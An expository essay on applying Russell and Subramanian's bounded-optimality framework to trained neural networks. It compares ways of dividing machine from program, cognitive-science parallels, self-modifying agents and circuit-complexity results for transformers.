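# What counts as the machine and what counts as the program when a neural network is trained

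## Bounded optimality and the parts of a trained network

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that act in the world. A program meets it if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the given environments. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian defined the idea precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They proposed it to replace perfect rationality, the older standard in economics and philosophy, which requires the best action at every instant. Outside trivial cases, no real machine meets this requirement, because working out the best action takes time.

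Anyone who applies the newer standard must first decide what the fixed machine is and which programs to compare on it. Both are fairly obvious for a chess program on a personal computer, but not for a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. A single multiplication is enough to show the difficulty.

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, asked Qwen-2.5, a small language model with 3 billion adjustable numbers, to calculate 378 × 64. The two replies they print begin with the same sentence, which offers a choice between the standard method and a calculator. One reply then uses the standard method and gets the correct total: 378 × 4 is 1512, 378 × 60 is 22680, and the sum is 24192. The other gives "the calculator's" result as 24048, which is wrong, and shows no working. The model was the same both times, and the replies differed only because Baptista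 and colleagues had let some chance into its choice of words.

One could blame the wrong answer, 24048, on a poor program, since a better program could have produced the right answer at once on the same machine. Or one could say that the program was about as good as a machine that must answer at once allows, and that a model which may write out its steps is a different and more capable machine. On the first diagnosis the model needs better training, and on the second it needs to be able to write out its steps. Larger models can solve harder problems without written steps, but they still have a limit. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, without written steps, most models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications, but five-digit ones are beyond frontier models.

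### The definitions of 1995

Russell and Subramanian begin outside the agent, with behaviour alone. Time runs in whole steps. At each step the agent receives a percept from a set O and performs an action from a set A. Write O^t for the set of possible percept histories up to step t. An agent function is then a mapping

f : O^t → A

which assigns an action to every history of percepts that the agent could have had. It is a complete table of behaviour, and it contains nothing about how the agent arrives at the entries. One possible entry is the null action, doing nothing, which is what an agent does while it is still thinking.

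An environment E has a set of states with a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that sets how much of the current state the agent perceives. An agent function f and an environment E together determine the whole history of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E).

Next comes the inside of the agent. Russell and Subramanian call the machine the "architecture" and write it M. Researchers on neural networks use "architecture" for something else, so "machine" is the safer word here. M is a fixed interpreter that runs a program for one time step:

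M : L_M × I × O → I × A

The program space L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and I is the set of M's internal states. M takes a program, its current internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. On a personal computer, the internal state is roughly the contents of working memory. A physical machine can execute only finitely many instructions in one step, so a slow program will often have no decision ready. M then returns the null action or repeats the previous action.

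A program l running on M interacts with its environment in a loop. The filter yields a percept, M turns it into an action and a new internal state, and the action changes the environment, which yields the next percept. The agent function Agent(l, M) specifies what the agent does after every possible percept history, and this is the behaviour that l implements on M. Each action depends only on the stored internal state and the present percept, so it cannot depend on the future.

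Not every agent function has a program behind it. Those that do make up the feasible set:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program *eventually* returns the right output. It is feasible on M only if some program in L_M returns the right output at the right step. In chess, for example, a programmer can write an exhaustive search that would find the optimal minimax move in any position (the move that is best against the best replies), so the function from positions to such moves is computable. But the search might take 10^50 times too long. Under tournament rules the program loses on time, and the agent function it actually implements is that of a player who never moves.

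What remains is a way of scoring behaviour. The designer supplies a utility function U, which gives a real number to each history of environment states. The agent itself need not contain any representation of U. The value of an agent function is the utility of the history it brings about, and the value of a program is the value of the function it implements on its machine:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

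If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, E stands for a set of environments, and V is the average over the set, weighted by each one's probability.

With these pieces Russell and Subramanian can state both standards. A perfectly rational agent has the function f_opt that maximises V over all agent functions whatever. Nothing in f_opt depends on M, and so it usually lies outside Feasible(M). A bounded-optimal agent has the program

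l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M

or in words, the program in L_M with the highest expected utility when it runs on M in the given environments. The maximisation has moved from behaviours to programs, and designers do have control over programs.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses the example of tournament chess against human grandmasters on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes are 2^26 bits, so the memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Far fewer of these programs play legal chess, but the set is finite, so at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Any program with that score qualifies as l_opt. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says the purpose of bounded optimality was to provide a definition of intelligence that necessarily has a solution.

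The definition of bounded optimality depends on the machine by design, so a different program may be best on a computer with half the memory or twice the speed. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which constant factors of this kind do not matter. Bounded optimality defines the best program, l_opt, as an argmax but gives no method for finding it, and no one has reported l_opt for chess on an 8-megabyte computer, for example.

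### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers in it. One common building block, in the notation of Baptista and colleagues, is

NN(x) = W₂ act(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The input x is a list of numbers. The block multiplies it by a table of numbers W₁, adds the list b₁, applies a simple function act to every entry (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), then multiplies by W₂ and adds b₂. The network architecture specifies the operations, their order, and the number and size of the layers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that fill W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. The architecture and weights together determine which function the network computes, as Wolfram explains in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* The same architecture with different weights computes a different function.

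A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Engineers choose the number of layers in advance, so a pass goes through the same sequence of layers whether the problem is 2 × 3 or 378 × 64. Most current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text draws on other positions through weighted averages in each layer.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until there are on the order of ten thousand tokens. A forward pass takes the text so far and returns only the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

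Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities fit real text. It works by lowering a number called the loss. With θ for all the weights together and π for the probabilities that the network returns, the loss is

loss(θ) = − Σ log π(next token | tokens before it; θ)

where the sum runs over every position in the training text. The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really did come next. The training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, starts from some setting of the weights, works out on a sample of text in which direction a small change in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little that way, and repeats. Developers often add later rounds with a different target, such as a smaller set of specialised texts or a reward that stands in for human preferences. In all of these rounds the weights change and the architecture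 ordinarily stays as it was.

To produce a reply, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities; the two replies on 378 × 64 were produced by drawing at random. The weights stay the same throughout. Each pass adds only its chosen token to the text that later passes read. When a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer and reads them back in this way, those tokens are its chain of thought. The limit on how much text a model can take in is 4,096 tokens for one version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and up to 128,000 for some of its successors.

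The network runs on a chip, which stores the weights in limited memory, performs a limited number of operations per second, and rounds real numbers to a limited number of bits.

### Where to draw the line between machine and program

Training looks much like a search for l_opt. The negative of the loss corresponds to utility, the training text to the environments, and gradient descent tries one setting of the weights after another. But Russell and Subramanian take M and L_M as given, while the training procedure specifies neither, only a loss and a list of numbers to adjust. Engineers chose the architecture before training, someone bought the chips, and whoever deploys the model decides whether it may generate text before it answers. Any of these could count as part of the fixed machine or as part of the programs being compared.

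In a passing remark about a simple mail-sorting agent, Russell and Subramanian (1995) mention the largest neural network "that fits in M", where M is the machine. This wording suggests that a network is something the machine holds and runs, so its architecture belongs with the program. That is natural when the machine is a computer, but it does not help much with 378 × 64, where the chip, the architecture and the weights could all be the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

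Experiments on related tasks support both diagnoses of that sum. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1 per cent accuracy, and a larger network of twelve layers did no better. They then trained on examples that at first included the intermediate steps, and removed those steps a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. A two-layer network trained this way reached 100 per cent. The two-layer architecture was therefore adequate, but ordinary training had found a poor program for it, so a wrong immediate answer is not by itself evidence of a weak machine.

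Other results favour the pencil-and-paper diagnosis. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines small two-part problems in which one unknown, a, depends on another, b.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found no sign of the value of b inside the model before the chain of thought began; the model computed it in the chain from the numbers in the problem. One of the tests, which swaps internal states between paired problems, was inconclusive at those early positions. Without a chain, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 69 per cent of random problems of this type correctly. It answered 76 per cent of the study's own problems correctly, but only 38 per cent when both operations were subtractions. So the same weights can do part of the computation without a written chain, and how much they can do depends on the problem.

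Letting a model write out its steps does not guarantee a good program either, because what the program writes, and in what order, can be well or poorly chosen. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small transformer working on 983 × 43 wrote correct partial products but then gave 43992 instead of 42269. The format of its written steps required it to add up to nine numbers in a single step. In tests by Baptista and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 made a similar slip on 473 × 45. It correctly wrote 2365 and 18920 but added them to get 21385 instead of 21285. The model got the sum right when the prompt included a worked example that keeps a running total. However, the same example led it to a wildly wrong answer for 874 × 25, which it had solved correctly without the example.

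A more radical objection is that all of this holds the transformer fixed for no good reason. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers kept asking why transformers cannot multiply when they should have asked what multiplication requires. With the products of the digits laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a model that repeatedly applies one local rule can do long multiplication with 321 parameters. If we compare architectures as well as weights, a transformer with billions of parameters is very wasteful for this task, though it does many other things.

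There are, then, at least four places to draw the line:

- On the hardware reading, the machine is the chip, with its memory, speed and rounded arithmetic, and the program is everything that runs on it, network architecture and weights alike.
- On the forward-pass reading, the machine is a network architecture that runs once from input to output, and the program is a setting of its weights.
- The parameter-space reading fixes only a budget of parameters, and every network that keeps within the budget competes, whatever its wiring.
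- On the chain-of-thought reading, the machine is the architecture together with the text it generates and reads back, and the program is the setting of the weights that steers the whole sequence of passes.

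## Four ways to assign the roles of machine and program

The 1995 definitions don't specify what M is, but they restrict the choice. M has to be the same interpreter for every program in the comparison, L_M has to contain all the programs that M can run, and a program gets credit only for actions that M produces in time. A reader can check on paper whether an assignment of roles meets these conditions, but determining which assignment fits a particular system requires facts about that system, such as whether its engineers could have picked another chip or how long its users will wait for an answer.

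### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian themselves assigned the roles for a system that uses neural networks. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the zip code on each letter and routes the letter to a bin. The decision procedures are networks of various sizes, each of which takes an image of the address and recommends a bin after a known running time. An agent program is a list of these networks in a fixed order, and the machine runs them one after another on the same image. When the next letter arrives, the machine follows the best recommendation it has so far for the current letter, or drops that letter into a reject bin if it has none.

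In the hardware reading, the chip is the machine, and a whole network, including its wiring and weights, is part of the program. The algorithm that trained the networks is neither machine nor program, and Russell and Subramanian place it outside the agent.

For the mathematics they reduce each decision procedure to two numbers and call it a rule. The quality q is the expected utility of acting on the rule's recommendation at the start of an episode, and t is the running time. Their smallest example has three rules:

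- r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If there is a fixed deadline t_d, the best program turns out to be a single rule:

r* = argmax of q_i over all rules with t_i ≤ t_d

If the deadline is 6 seconds, r3 finishes too late and r2 is optimal. Running r1 first as a precaution would be a mistake, because r1 and r2 together take 7 seconds and the agent would be left with r1's recommendation. On a machine twice as fast, with the same letters, rules and deadline, the running times fall to 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. Each rule then meets the deadline, and r3 is optimal.

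In a real sorting office, letters arrive at unpredictable times. A short network followed by a longer one can beat any single network, because the agent can use the short network's answer if the next letter comes early. Russell and Subramanian simulated this with 40 networks. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing resources. The sorter that inspired the example ran just one network on its chip. An engineer who compared only single networks would have searched only part of L_M and might have called the wrong program optimal.

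The paper also has a theorem about learned programs. Suppose that for each running time the learning algorithm finds a rule within ε of the best one and estimates the quality of each rule to within ε_q. Then, with high probability, the program assembled from these rules falls short of l_opt by at most ε + 2ε_q. This bound does not depend on the time spent on learning. However, the first condition is hard for neural networks to meet, as the failure of ordinary training on four-digit multiplication showed.

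### The four readings side by side

| Reading | Fixed machine | What the search may vary | Limited resource | One time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | the chip, with its memory, speed and rounding | network architecture, weights and any surrounding code | seconds and bytes | a fixed slice of real time |
| Forward-pass | one network architecture, run once per answer | the weights | layers, and the width of each layer | one pass, from question to answer |
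| Parameter-space | a parameter budget, plus something that can run any network within it | wiring and weights | number of parameters | one evaluation of the network, however long it takes |
| Chain-of-thought | one network architecture, plus the loop that feeds its text back to it | the weights | tokens | one pass, which adds one token |

All four can be made to fit the 1995 definition of M. The internal state is empty on the forward-pass reading, because nothing carries over from one answer to the next. On the chain-of-thought reading, the internal state is the text so far. While the model is writing intermediate tokens, its action is the null action, like that of a chess program that has not yet chosen a move. These two readings may share the same architecture and set of possible weights, and they differ only in whether anything carries over from one pass to the next.

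The parameter-space reading is incomplete because a budget restricts which programs may compete but does not run them. The reading must also specify what runs the competing networks and whether running time matters. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a study of agents for unfamiliar games, does this in one of its conditions with a small language for describing networks and caps on both parameters and arithmetic per step.

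To find out which role a part plays in an actual training project, one can ask three questions about it. Does it stay fixed during the search? Does the search choose it? Does using it use up time, memory or anything else that affects the agent's score?

The chip belongs to the machine because it usually stays fixed, the search does not choose it, and the agent pays for every second of its use. The weights belong to the program because gradient descent chooses them. Whether the architecture belongs to the machine or the program depends on how much one counts as the search. The architecture never changes within one training run. But if a company trains twenty architectures and keeps the best, the company's search chose the architecture, even though each run held its own fixed. The forward-pass reading describes a single run, and the hardware reading describes the whole project.

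Generated text is part of the internal state because the program writes it while running. It is neither fixed during the search nor chosen by it. Allowing or forbidding the program to generate text, however, changes the machine.

Whether running something uses the agent's own resources matters most for classifying the learning algorithm. Like the chip, gradient descent stays the same throughout the search and is not chosen by it, so on the first two questions it would look like part of the machine. But running it does not use the agent's resources. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) makes this distinction for theories of the human mind. It separates the resources needed to find the optimal program from those needed to execute it, and counts only the second against the agent, so the search can use any method that works. Lewis's group at the University of Michigan has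 since turned to reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and reward, to derive the behaviour its theories predict. In the same way, months of training do not count against a network on any of the four readings, though the 40 milliseconds it takes to answer may.

### Programs for one level, data for another

More than one of these readings can be true at once. Computers routinely run interpreters on top of other interpreters, and a neural network on a chip is an example. The chip runs some code a, which reads in a list of weights w and carries out the operations of an architecture. To the chip, w is data. But the chip and the code together make up a second machine, which behaves differently for different w, and w is the program for that machine.

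This explains why writers use the word "program" in ways that seem incompatible. According to *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024), learning a function means converging to a program for a fixed evaluator, and the program consists of the network's weights. In *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a mathematical study of very wide networks, the program is the procedure that computes the network's output from given values of the input and parameters, so the weights are among the values fed in. The two usages are consistent because they describe different levels of the stack.

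The levels are related in a way that follows directly from the definitions. What the chip runs is the pair (a, w). Hold a constant and let w vary, and the resulting pairs form a set S_a, which is only a part of everything the chip can run. So if the environments, the utility function and the timing are the same,

max of V over S_a ≤ max of V over L_chip

A network with the best possible weights for its architecture may therefore be a poor use of its chip. For example, a tiny local rule can do long multiplication, so even a transformer with perfect weights would be a wasteful program for a chip used only for long multiplication. But if a network is the best program for its chip, then no other weights for the same architecture would have done better on that chip.

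Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, objects to calling networks programs, arguing that deep networks usually run on computers but are not fundamentally algorithmic. Lee's example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its code describes how to build and use a very large body of data, but contains no chain of reasoning about Go. The skill lies far more in the data produced by training than in the steps of the code.

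Lee's point seems right as a description of AlphaGo, but it weakens the hardware reading less than one might expect. Russell and Subramanian treat anything M can run as a program, whether or not a person could follow its steps. In their chess example they counted every way of filling the program memory, so l_opt does not depend on how much of the memory holds instructions and how much holds tables of numbers. Lee's point does rule out a narrower view on which only the instructions, and not the weights, count as the program.

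### An invented example

The effect of the choice is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are made up. Three networks answer the same kind of question on the same chip:

| Network | Memory | Time per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large network that answers in one pass | 8 GB | 40 ms | 0.80 |
| B, a looped network, which applies the same layers several times within one pass | 1 GB | 90 ms | 0.78 |
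| C, a small network that writes a chain of thought | 1 GB | 2 s | 0.95 |

Utility here is accuracy minus any penalty for time. If answers are worthless after 50 milliseconds, A is optimal because only A finishes in time. If the device has 1 GB of memory and there is no penalty for time, A does not fit, and C beats B. If the operator also bars the network from generating text before it answers, C is ruled out too, leaving only B.

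With a price on time and no limit on memory, Russell and Subramanian's result for fixed time costs applies. The best program is the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where c is the price per second. At a price of 0.10 the three networks score

A: 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.796
B: 0.78 − 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.771
C: 0.95 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.750

so A wins. At 0.05 they score 0.798, 0.7755 and 0.850, and C wins. A and C tie when 0.15 = 1.96c, which is at a price of about 0.077. At that price both are bounded-optimal.

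B is slower and less accurate than A, so it is never optimal when A is allowed. But with 1 GB of memory and a penalty of 0.10 per second, B is the best of the three even if chains of thought are permitted, scoring 0.771 against 0.750 for the next best. Someone who saw only B's answers could not tell whether B was a poor choice or the best possible network under tight limits.

In this example, a memory cap is part of the machine M. A ban on generated text also changes M, because it removes the loop that feeds the text back. A deadline or a penalty for delay belongs mainly to the utility function, as Russell and Subramanian point out, because it determines how much an answer is worth at each moment. So two people can agree about the machine and still disagree about which network is optimal if they have different users in mind. For example, calling C the best of the three networks assumes that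 users are patient.

### The same boundary in cognitive science

Psychologists argued about where to draw this line long before language models existed. In their case, the machine is the mind's fixed equipment, called its functional or cognitive architecture, and the program is what a person knows, believes and wants. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn calls identifying this architecture the most fundamental problem in the field.

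Pylyshyn's simplest illustration is a pocket calculator whose last digit is sometimes off by one. The error comes from the size of the registers that store its numbers and the way it rounds numbers that don't fit. Pylyshyn assigns these features to the architecture. They are not quite physical facts, because calculators built from entirely different parts could have registers of the same size, and they need not have anything to do with how the calculator computes, say, a logarithm. On the hardware reading, a chip's rounded arithmetic belongs to the machine for much the same reason.

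The next illustration is a box that transmits English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order is reversed. This order comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", but an observer might conclude that the wiring forces it. If the box transmits French or German instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

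Pylyshyn draws a test from such cases. If a regularity changes in a way that makes sense when a person's beliefs or goals change, it is "cognitively penetrable" and does not come from the architecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* initially defines a system as cognitively impenetrable if information in central memory, typically beliefs and utilities, has no direct influence on how the system operates.

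The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it while focusing on one landmark, and press a button when they could "see" another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space, which would be a fact about the architecture. Pylyshyn and colleagues repeated the task but asked participants to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another. The time they took no longer depended on the distance. On Pylyshyn's account, people in the original experiment took longer because they knew how scanning a real map works and imagined doing the same. The result shows that the architecture does not force the delay, but mental images could still have some other spatial property that neither task reveals.

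A rough counterpart of this test for neural networks is to keep the architecture and change everything else. The multiplication experiments in effect did this by changing the course of training, and their success showed that the architecture was not to blame. The test works less well in the other direction, because a mistake that a model makes whatever the prompt could come from the architecture or from weights that no prompt can override. Pylyshyn allows that people acquire some of their fixed capacity through maturation or practice, so the equivalent of trained weights may count as architecture once training is over. At that further level, the trained model is the machine and the prompt is its program.

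Lewis and colleagues use the 1995 definitions to propose a machine, derive the best program for it, and compare the predicted behaviour with that of real people. One of their cases is a dispute about why people slow down when doing two tasks at once. Participants name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a button in response to a visual pattern. They earn more points for speed and lose points if they press the button before naming the tone. They respond to the pattern more slowly than they would if it were their only task. Some psychologists attribute this delay to the machine, arguing that a bottleneck lets the mind select only one response at a time. Others attribute it to the program, a strategy of holding back the second response to avoid the penalty.

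Lewis and colleagues describe two machines that are identical except that one can select only one response at a time and the other can select several. The best program for each machine produces the slowdown, so the slowdown by itself is not evidence of a bottleneck. The exact timings favour the machine with the bottleneck, whose predictions were significantly closer to the human data. Defining the machines showed that both accounts were coherent and that the usual evidence could not separate them, but finding a difference required measurements.

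The method also has a weakness that applies to neural networks. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) explain that theories of this kind assume optimality and do not test it. If people do worse than predicted, the theorist revises the account of their limits. Taken to the extreme, this would make any behaviour optimal, because one can always describe a machine that can run only the program that produces it, and that program is then trivially the best. Even a poor network would be bounded-optimal if the machine were defined as the network itself. Calling a network optimal for its machine is therefore informative only if there are independent grounds for saying what the machine is. As a partial safeguard, Lewis and colleagues ask the theorist to show also that a less limited machine predicts the behaviour less well.

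Even with good evidence, where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. Lewis and colleagues' second model is of people checking a row of letter strings for non-words. They note that they could treat noise in vision either as a limit of the agent or as a property of what the environment presents to it. They choose the environment because this lets them study the effect of delays in the eyes and hands separately. They also quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1955 that what we call the environment may lie partly "within the skin of the biological organism". Similarly, when a language model chooses tokens at random, one can assign the random draw to the machine or to the environment. Either way, the weights have to be judged by their average result over many draws, so a single answer to 378 × 64, correct or incorrect, is not enough.

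### Agents that change the machine

All of this assumes that something stays fixed while the agent runs. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring consider what happens when nothing does. They first split M into three parts: a reference machine such as a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation), a number of computing steps per interaction, and an amount of memory. The memory has to hold both the agent's code and its working notes, so a longer program leaves less room for notes. Similarly, a language model's weights and the text it is processing must fit in the same memory on the chip.

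Orseau and Ring consider it reasonable to read bounded optimality as covering programs that rewrite themselves. At each step, such a program outputs an action and the program to run at the next step, which may be the same one or an improved one. This fits the 1995 framework as long as every later version stays within the same time and memory limits. One can treat the current version as part of the internal state and the initial version as the program the search chooses.

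At the next stage, Orseau and Ring make the agent part of its environment. The environment stores the agent's code, can alter it, and carries out its computations. It also determines how much computing the agent gets, so there is no longer a separate allowance of computing steps. The agent's actions can improve the physical device that runs it. The designers limit only the length of the initial program. After that, the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

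One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed local rule. The agent is a square block of cells, and it scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Stray patterns from outside can destroy the heart. As the block reacts to these patterns, it may drift away from its original cells, and then it is no longer obvious which cells are the agent. Bounded optimality still has meaning under this definition because an optimal starting block exists, but there is no useful way to specify the machine M beyond stating the laws of the grid.

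Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow systems this approach is a step backward from the 1995 definitions, because it makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. It matters little for a language model that only answers questions, because the chain of thought changes the text but not the weights, the architecture or the chip. It would matter for an agent that retrains itself or redesigns its own hardware. Russell and Subramanian foresaw a milder version of the problem. If the learning algorithm is inside the agent and the program is too small to hold everything it might need, there may be no stable optimum, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

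### Asymptotic bounded optimality

One objection is that most of these distinctions are too fine to be worth making. Chips get faster every year, and a theory whose conclusions change with every new chip would be of little use. Computer scientists solved the same problem for ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows like n log n or like n², not whether one computer performs each step twice as fast as another.

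Russell and Subramanian carry this over to agents. Write kM for the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M if there is some constant k such that, for every rival program l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

The inequality means that l on the improved machine does at least as well on average as any rival on the original one. The worst-case version compares the lowest values that the programs reach in environments of complexity n, and requires the inequality to hold for every n above some threshold. For classical problems, where only the time a program takes to reach the correct output matters, the worst-case version matches the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

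These programs determine when to stop by weighing the quality of an answer against the delay. Letting one run k times longer would therefore not be a well-defined change, which is why the machine is sped up instead.

Of the three mail-sorting rules, only r2 meets the strict standard when the deadline is 6 seconds. Under the weaker standard, r3 also qualifies, because it would finish in time on a machine just one-sixth faster, and its quality of 0.7 would then be higher than anything possible on the original machine. Rule r1 does not qualify, because no increase in speed would raise its quality above 0.2.

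The weaker standard also allows a single program for all deadlines. Russell and Subramanian build it by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, one after another. With the three rules, this sequence is nothing, then r1, then r1 again, then r3. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The best possible program, r1 followed by r2, is then worth 0.25. The all-purpose program is worth only 0.16 on the same machine, because it wastes time repeating r1 and finishes r3 too late. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes r1 after half a second and r3 after 2.75 seconds, and is worth about 0.55. A machine four times as fast is always enough to make up for not knowing the deadline if the component programs are themselves optimal, although the program also needs to know when to stop if taking longer lowers the value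 of the result.

The objection is largely correct for differences in speed and size. Russell and Subramanian expect designs that meet the weaker standard to remain good over a fairly wide range of machines, provided the machine is neither so small that every small change matters nor so powerful that it can compute the best action. They also sensibly require that k not be enormous. In the invented example with a 50-millisecond deadline, C would need a chip 40 times as fast to answer in time, and it is debatable whether that is a detail or a different product. B would need a chip less than twice as fast, but it would still be less accurate than A at any speed, so even here a constant factor does not cover every difference between networks.

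The case is harder when the machines differ in kind. Speeding up a single forward pass by a factor of k only makes the same answer arrive sooner. Even if kM is interpreted more generously, as a network with k times as many layers, the number of layers is fixed before the length of the problem is known, while a chain of thought can grow with the problem. If some problems need ever more sequential steps as they get longer, no constant k will make the forward-pass machine equal to the chain-of-thought machine, and the choice between the two readings matters however much hardware improves. If a fixed number of layers could always do the same work in parallel, the objection would hold here too. Which of these is true is a question for complexity theory, the study of what machines with limited resources can compute.

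## Theorems on what each machine can compute

Whether a fixed number of layers can do in parallel what a chain of thought does in sequence depends on the problem. Imagine five objects in a row, A B C D E, and a list of n moves that each rearrange the row. The task is to find the final order. Suppose the moves are to swap the first two objects, then shift every object one place to the left (the leftmost goes to the far end), then swap the last two. The row becomes B A C D E, then A C D E B, and finally A C D B E. Mathematicians call each move a permutation, and there are 120 permutations of five objects, including the one that leaves everything in place.

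A person would make the moves one at a time, which takes n steps. Some methods multiply numbers in a fixed number of parallel stages, however many digits the numbers have, although long multiplication also looks like a sequence of steps. No one knows such a method for permutations of five objects, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

### Circuits, depth and counting

Complexity theorists study parallel computation using Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates connected by wires. Each gate takes in bits (0 or 1) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The wires never form a loop, so every bit travels from the inputs towards the output.

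The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates along a path have to work one after another, but gates at the same level can all work at once, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, which means that some simple procedure can construct the circuit for any given n. Without this condition, a circuit family can solve problems that no computer program can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding, for every N, whether the Nth Turing machine in a numbered list ever halts. A circuit family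 can do this because the circuit for length N can have the right answer wired in, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

AC0 is the class of problems that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. Constant depth means the depth is the same for every input length n. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. TC0 is the same except that it also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

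Majority gates let a circuit count. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether most of n bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is odd. Adding majority gates makes both easy. A majority gate with some constant inputs can test whether at least m of the bits are 1. To determine whether the number of 1s is odd, a circuit can check for every odd m at once whether at least m bits are 1 but not at least m + 1, then combine the results with an OR gate. This takes only a few levels, however large n is.

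The permutation problem is simpler when the only moves are "swap the first two objects" and "do nothing", because the final order then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. TC0 circuits can therefore solve this version, but AC0 circuits cannot.

With all 120 permutations, counting no longer seems to be enough. The best known parallel method combines neighbouring moves in pairs. Two permutations in a row equal one permutation, which a circuit can look up in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. Sixteen moves become eight, then four, two and one, in four rounds. A thousand moves take ten rounds. For n moves, the circuit's depth grows in proportion to log n, which puts the problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs.

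TC0 lies inside NC1, and no one has proved that the two differ. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the permutation problem with five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A procedure that adds only constant depth can translate any other problem in NC1 into a list of permutations. If TC0 circuits could solve the permutation problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

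### A forward pass as a circuit

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that place transformers in these classes. Researchers treat a transformer as a device that reads n tokens and answers yes or no. For the permutations, the question can be whether the n moves together put the row back in its original order. The number of layers stays fixed as n grows. In the forward-pass reading, this device is the machine, and a setting of the weights solves the problem only if it gives the right answer for every input of every length.

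In each layer, attention lets every position i collect information from other positions j. The layer first multiplies the numbers at each position by tables of weights to get three new lists, a query q, a key k and a value v. It then calculates

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The score s_ij is high when the query at i matches the key at j. The second line, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and y_i is the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

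A circuit can copy all this piece by piece. One small sub-circuit does the multiplications at a single position, and n copies of it handle all the positions at once. Another computes the score for one pair of positions, and n² copies handle all the pairs. Only the sums over positions have more inputs as n grows, and majority gates can add n numbers in a constant number of levels. The circuit for one layer therefore has the same depth for every n, and so does the circuit for the whole network, because the number of layers is fixed. For example, if each layer took 20 levels of gates, a 30-layer network would need 600 levels whether the text had ten tokens or ten million, though the circuit for the longer text would be much wider.

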